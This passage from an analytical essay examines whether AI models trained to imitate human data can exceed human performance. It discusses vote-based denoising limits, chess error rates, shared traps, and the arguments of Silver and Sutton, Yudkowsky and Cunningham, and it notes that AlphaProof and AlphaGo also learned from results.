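Suppose every situation has one right action, which earns a reward of 1, and all other actions earn 0. A perfect vote is always right where the right action $y^*$ is the demonstrators' most common choice, and always wrong elsewhere. Leaving ties aside, its average reward is

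$$V = \text{share of situations in which } \bar{f}(y^*|x) > \bar{f}(y|x) \text{ for every wrong } y.$$

Adding more demonstrators of the same kind would not change $V$, because they would choose in the same proportions. For example, the chess crowd whose vote scored 60 would still score 60 with a billion members.

A moderate temperature can sometimes beat the vote. But changing the temperature never changes how the actions rank, so where a wrong action is more likely than the right one, the right one gets at most half the probability. If the vote scores $V$, no temperature can therefore score more than $V + (1-V)/2$, which is 80% for that crowd.

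None of this means that the limit depends on the demonstrators' skill. Even the demonstrator in Proposition 3, who chose nine out of ten moves at random, can produce a perfect vote.

### A few points per move

Suppose a player makes a serious error on 5% of moves, independently from one move to the next. The chance of playing 40 moves without a serious error is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. Cutting the error rate to 2% raises that chance to $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%.

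| Moves | No serious error, at 5% per move | No serious error, at 2% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 1.8% |

This helps explain how ChessFormer 1000 could play about 500 points above its rating cap even though a low temperature improved its average move by only about two percentage points. It isn't a model of those games, because weak players often survive a serious error.

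The remaining 2% could be shared error. Suppose one position in fifty contains a trap that catches 55% of players. The average player then makes 1.1 errors per 100 moves by falling into traps and another 3.9 through scattered slips. The vote removes the slips but falls into every trap, so its error rate is 2%, compared with 5% for the average player, and adding more voters would not lower it.

Even the 45% figure holds only if the traps come up by chance. If a model always makes the same mistake in the same position, an opponent who has found one trap can exploit it by trying to steer every game towards that position.

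### Long solutions and missing ideas

The same arithmetic applies to a calculation with 200 steps. If people get each step right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, one person completes it correctly about once in 28,500 attempts, while a vote that always picks the most common choice at each step completes it correctly every time. Denoising alone can therefore produce a solution that no demonstrator would realistically have finished, as long as each step is the one they would most often take.

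Suppose a 40-step proof has 39 routine steps and one that needs an unusual idea. One mathematician in a thousand would have the idea, and most of the others would try the same standard method. Voting on each step gets the routine steps right but selects the standard method at the step that needs the idea, so the chance of completing the proof is zero, however reliable the other 39 steps are.

Sampling at temperature 1 would do slightly better here. With 95% accuracy on the routine steps, it would find the proof about once in 7,400 attempts, and someone who can check proofs could pick out the correct one. But if no demonstrator would ever take the crucial step, that step has zero probability in the mixture, and under the usual temperature formula it stays at zero at every temperature.

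A rare idea can still win the vote if each wrong alternative is rarer. That seems unlikely on hard problems, where people who miss the idea tend to use the same familiar methods.

### The case for a cap

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that copying people can reproduce many abilities to a competent level, but they think imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score.

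Their case rests partly on the expectation that strong models have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve them. They say progress from such data is demonstrably slowing, but don't give a measurement. The bound only partly supports them, because more text from the same kind of people leaves $V$ unchanged, but text from better-informed people could raise it.

They also argue that human data can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond current human understanding. For a vote among demonstrators, this is right when a result requires a step that none of them would take, but too strong when the result needs only a long chain of familiar steps. Some unproved theorems may be of that second kind.

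Silver and Sutton's argument about inherited assumptions comes closest to describing shared error. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. They say that people got past each view by testing it against the world. If nearly everybody gives the same false explanation, $V$ is close to zero on those questions, and denoising can't help.

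Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company focused on reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still believe language models can go a long way.

The bound therefore supports much of the case for a cap if a model trained on human data can only remove noise. The main disagreement is over whether that is true.

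### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already rejected it two years earlier, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, argues that predicting people's text can take more ability than producing it.

One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right has to predict the 89 and the 97 from the 8,633, which is much harder. He doesn't expect GPT models, OpenAI's family of language models, to manage this with large primes. But he argues that training would keep rewarding any improvement long after the model had surpassed the people who wrote the list.

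This argument doesn't involve denoising, but it is consistent with the bound. The writers knew the factors before they wrote down the product, so every record contains the right answer and $V$ is 100%. A model that matched the records perfectly would be right every time, even at temperature 1, although the writers themselves would do badly if asked to factor the products. The bound limits a model to the quality of the recorded answers, which can be far better than what their writers could have produced on demand.

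Ordinary text has the same feature. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers may not have been able to predict. Writers also spend hours polishing a passage that a model has to predict one word at a time.

A real network may not learn to make such predictions. The proofs about transcendence assume a learner that can fit any probabilities, which no real network can do. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that its argument is about the training task, while its title makes a claim about the trained models. Another points out that practically every task, including calculating digits of pi, can be done better than humans do it. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore safe but rather weak, since it rules out one reason to expect a cap without showing how far training will get.

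He also distinguishes making an error from predicting it. An actress who knows a man well enough can act out his mistakes without being prone to them herself. The experiments with Maia-2 are consistent with this, because the network contained much of what it needed for better moves while it was imitating weak players. But a vote doesn't draw on that ability, so it still returns the popular wrong answer, even if the network contains information that could have identified it as wrong.

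*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without finding the laws behind them. A model that had read only texts from before 1602 and was trained to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal would do better if it worked out how planets move. Training would therefore favour whatever parts of the model could do so.

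In this example, Brahe's journal is human data, but it records what he observed in the sky rather than his opinions. This weakens Silver and Sutton's point about inherited assumptions. People who attribute the planets' motion to spirits may still record the planets' positions correctly. A model could in principle learn the motion from those records while repeating the talk of spirits when asked for an explanation.

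*If Anyone Builds It* treats whether current methods are good enough for this as a separate question. It mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Five ways past people

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator could outperform people: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Only the first is denoising, and the bound applies to it in full.

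Abreu and colleagues later called specialization "skill selection." It needs no vote, so $V$ doesn't limit it, but the model still can't answer a question better than the specialists who wrote about it. Cunningham adds that specialization backfires on subjects where the least knowledgeable people talk the most, and he suggests conspiracy theories as an example.

Interpolation, close to what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation, can go further. Cunningham's model allows a small example, here with made-up numbers. Three unknown quantities are 10, 3 and 2. Ada has observed that

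- all three add up to 15;
- the first minus the second plus the third is 9.

She can work out that the second is 3 and the other two total 12, but not how the 12 divides. Bruno has observed the same total of 15, and that the first plus the second minus the third is 11, so he knows that the third is 2 and the other two total 13.

The first quantity minus the other two is 5. If Ada and Bruno each split their unknown total evenly, as in Cunningham's model, Ada calculates $6 - 3 - 6 = -3$ and Bruno calculates $6.5 - 6.5 - 2 = -2$. A vote among a million people like them would return one of these wrong answers, and an average would fall between them. A learner with both sets of observations can work out all three quantities and answer 5.

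It can do so only because Ada and Bruno wrote down what they had observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they had also written down their guesses about every other question, the model would learn the average of their beliefs, which here gives −2.5.

Priors are the expectations a learner brings to its data, such as how readily it looks for cycles. A model with better priors than ours might find a pattern in our records that we had missed. Cunningham thinks the wording of a request could then matter a great deal. The model would answer as people do if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but it might use the pattern if asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date. He knows of no clear case in which a language model has outperformed people this way.

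Cunningham uses "tacit knowledge" to mean what people can use in a judgement but can't explain. Many of us can recognise a good summary more easily than we can write one. In one study he cites, models trained on people's ratings wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he doubts that the human writers were aiming at quite the same goal. Training on ratings goes beyond copying because the ratings add information, but raters share errors too. Silver and Sutton write that systems that depend on human ratings face an "impenetrable ceiling" because they can't discover strategies that their raters undervalue.

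Cunningham concludes that noise and specialization are enough for transcendence. He thinks a model needs one of the other three for "super-strong" performance, which means matching or beating the best answer anybody gives to each question. This is consistent with the bound when answers are either right or wrong, because a vote can only choose an answer that somebody gave. He is slightly too strict about numerical answers. If the true value is 10, guesses of 9 and 11 average to exactly 10, although in a large crowd somebody's guess will usually be closer than the mean.

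He calls the evidence for superhuman imitation unclear. Many tests use human labels as the right answers, so a model would lose marks for correcting the labellers' errors.

### Systems that also learned from results

The best-documented programs that beat most people at mathematics learned from more than human examples, so they don't show how far denoising alone can carry a model. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in a form a computer can verify, performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using a formal proof system.

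AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs of its own for every human one. The proof system could expose mistakes that a vote would keep, so AlphaProof's medal is very weak evidence of how far denoising alone could have taken it.

The same difficulty arises in programming, where systems increasingly run their code and learn from what happens, as Silver and Sutton describe. If Anyone Builds It cites AlphaGo as a program that trained extensively on human games and still surpassed the best players, but AlphaGo also learned from the results of games against itself.

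Both sides can accept these successes. Silver and Sutton expect programs that learn from results to overtake people, and Yudkowsky doesn't think human ability was ever a limit. A direct test would need a strong model that had learned only by predicting human text. In 2024, one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay already called that case academic because developers had added so many other kinds of training.
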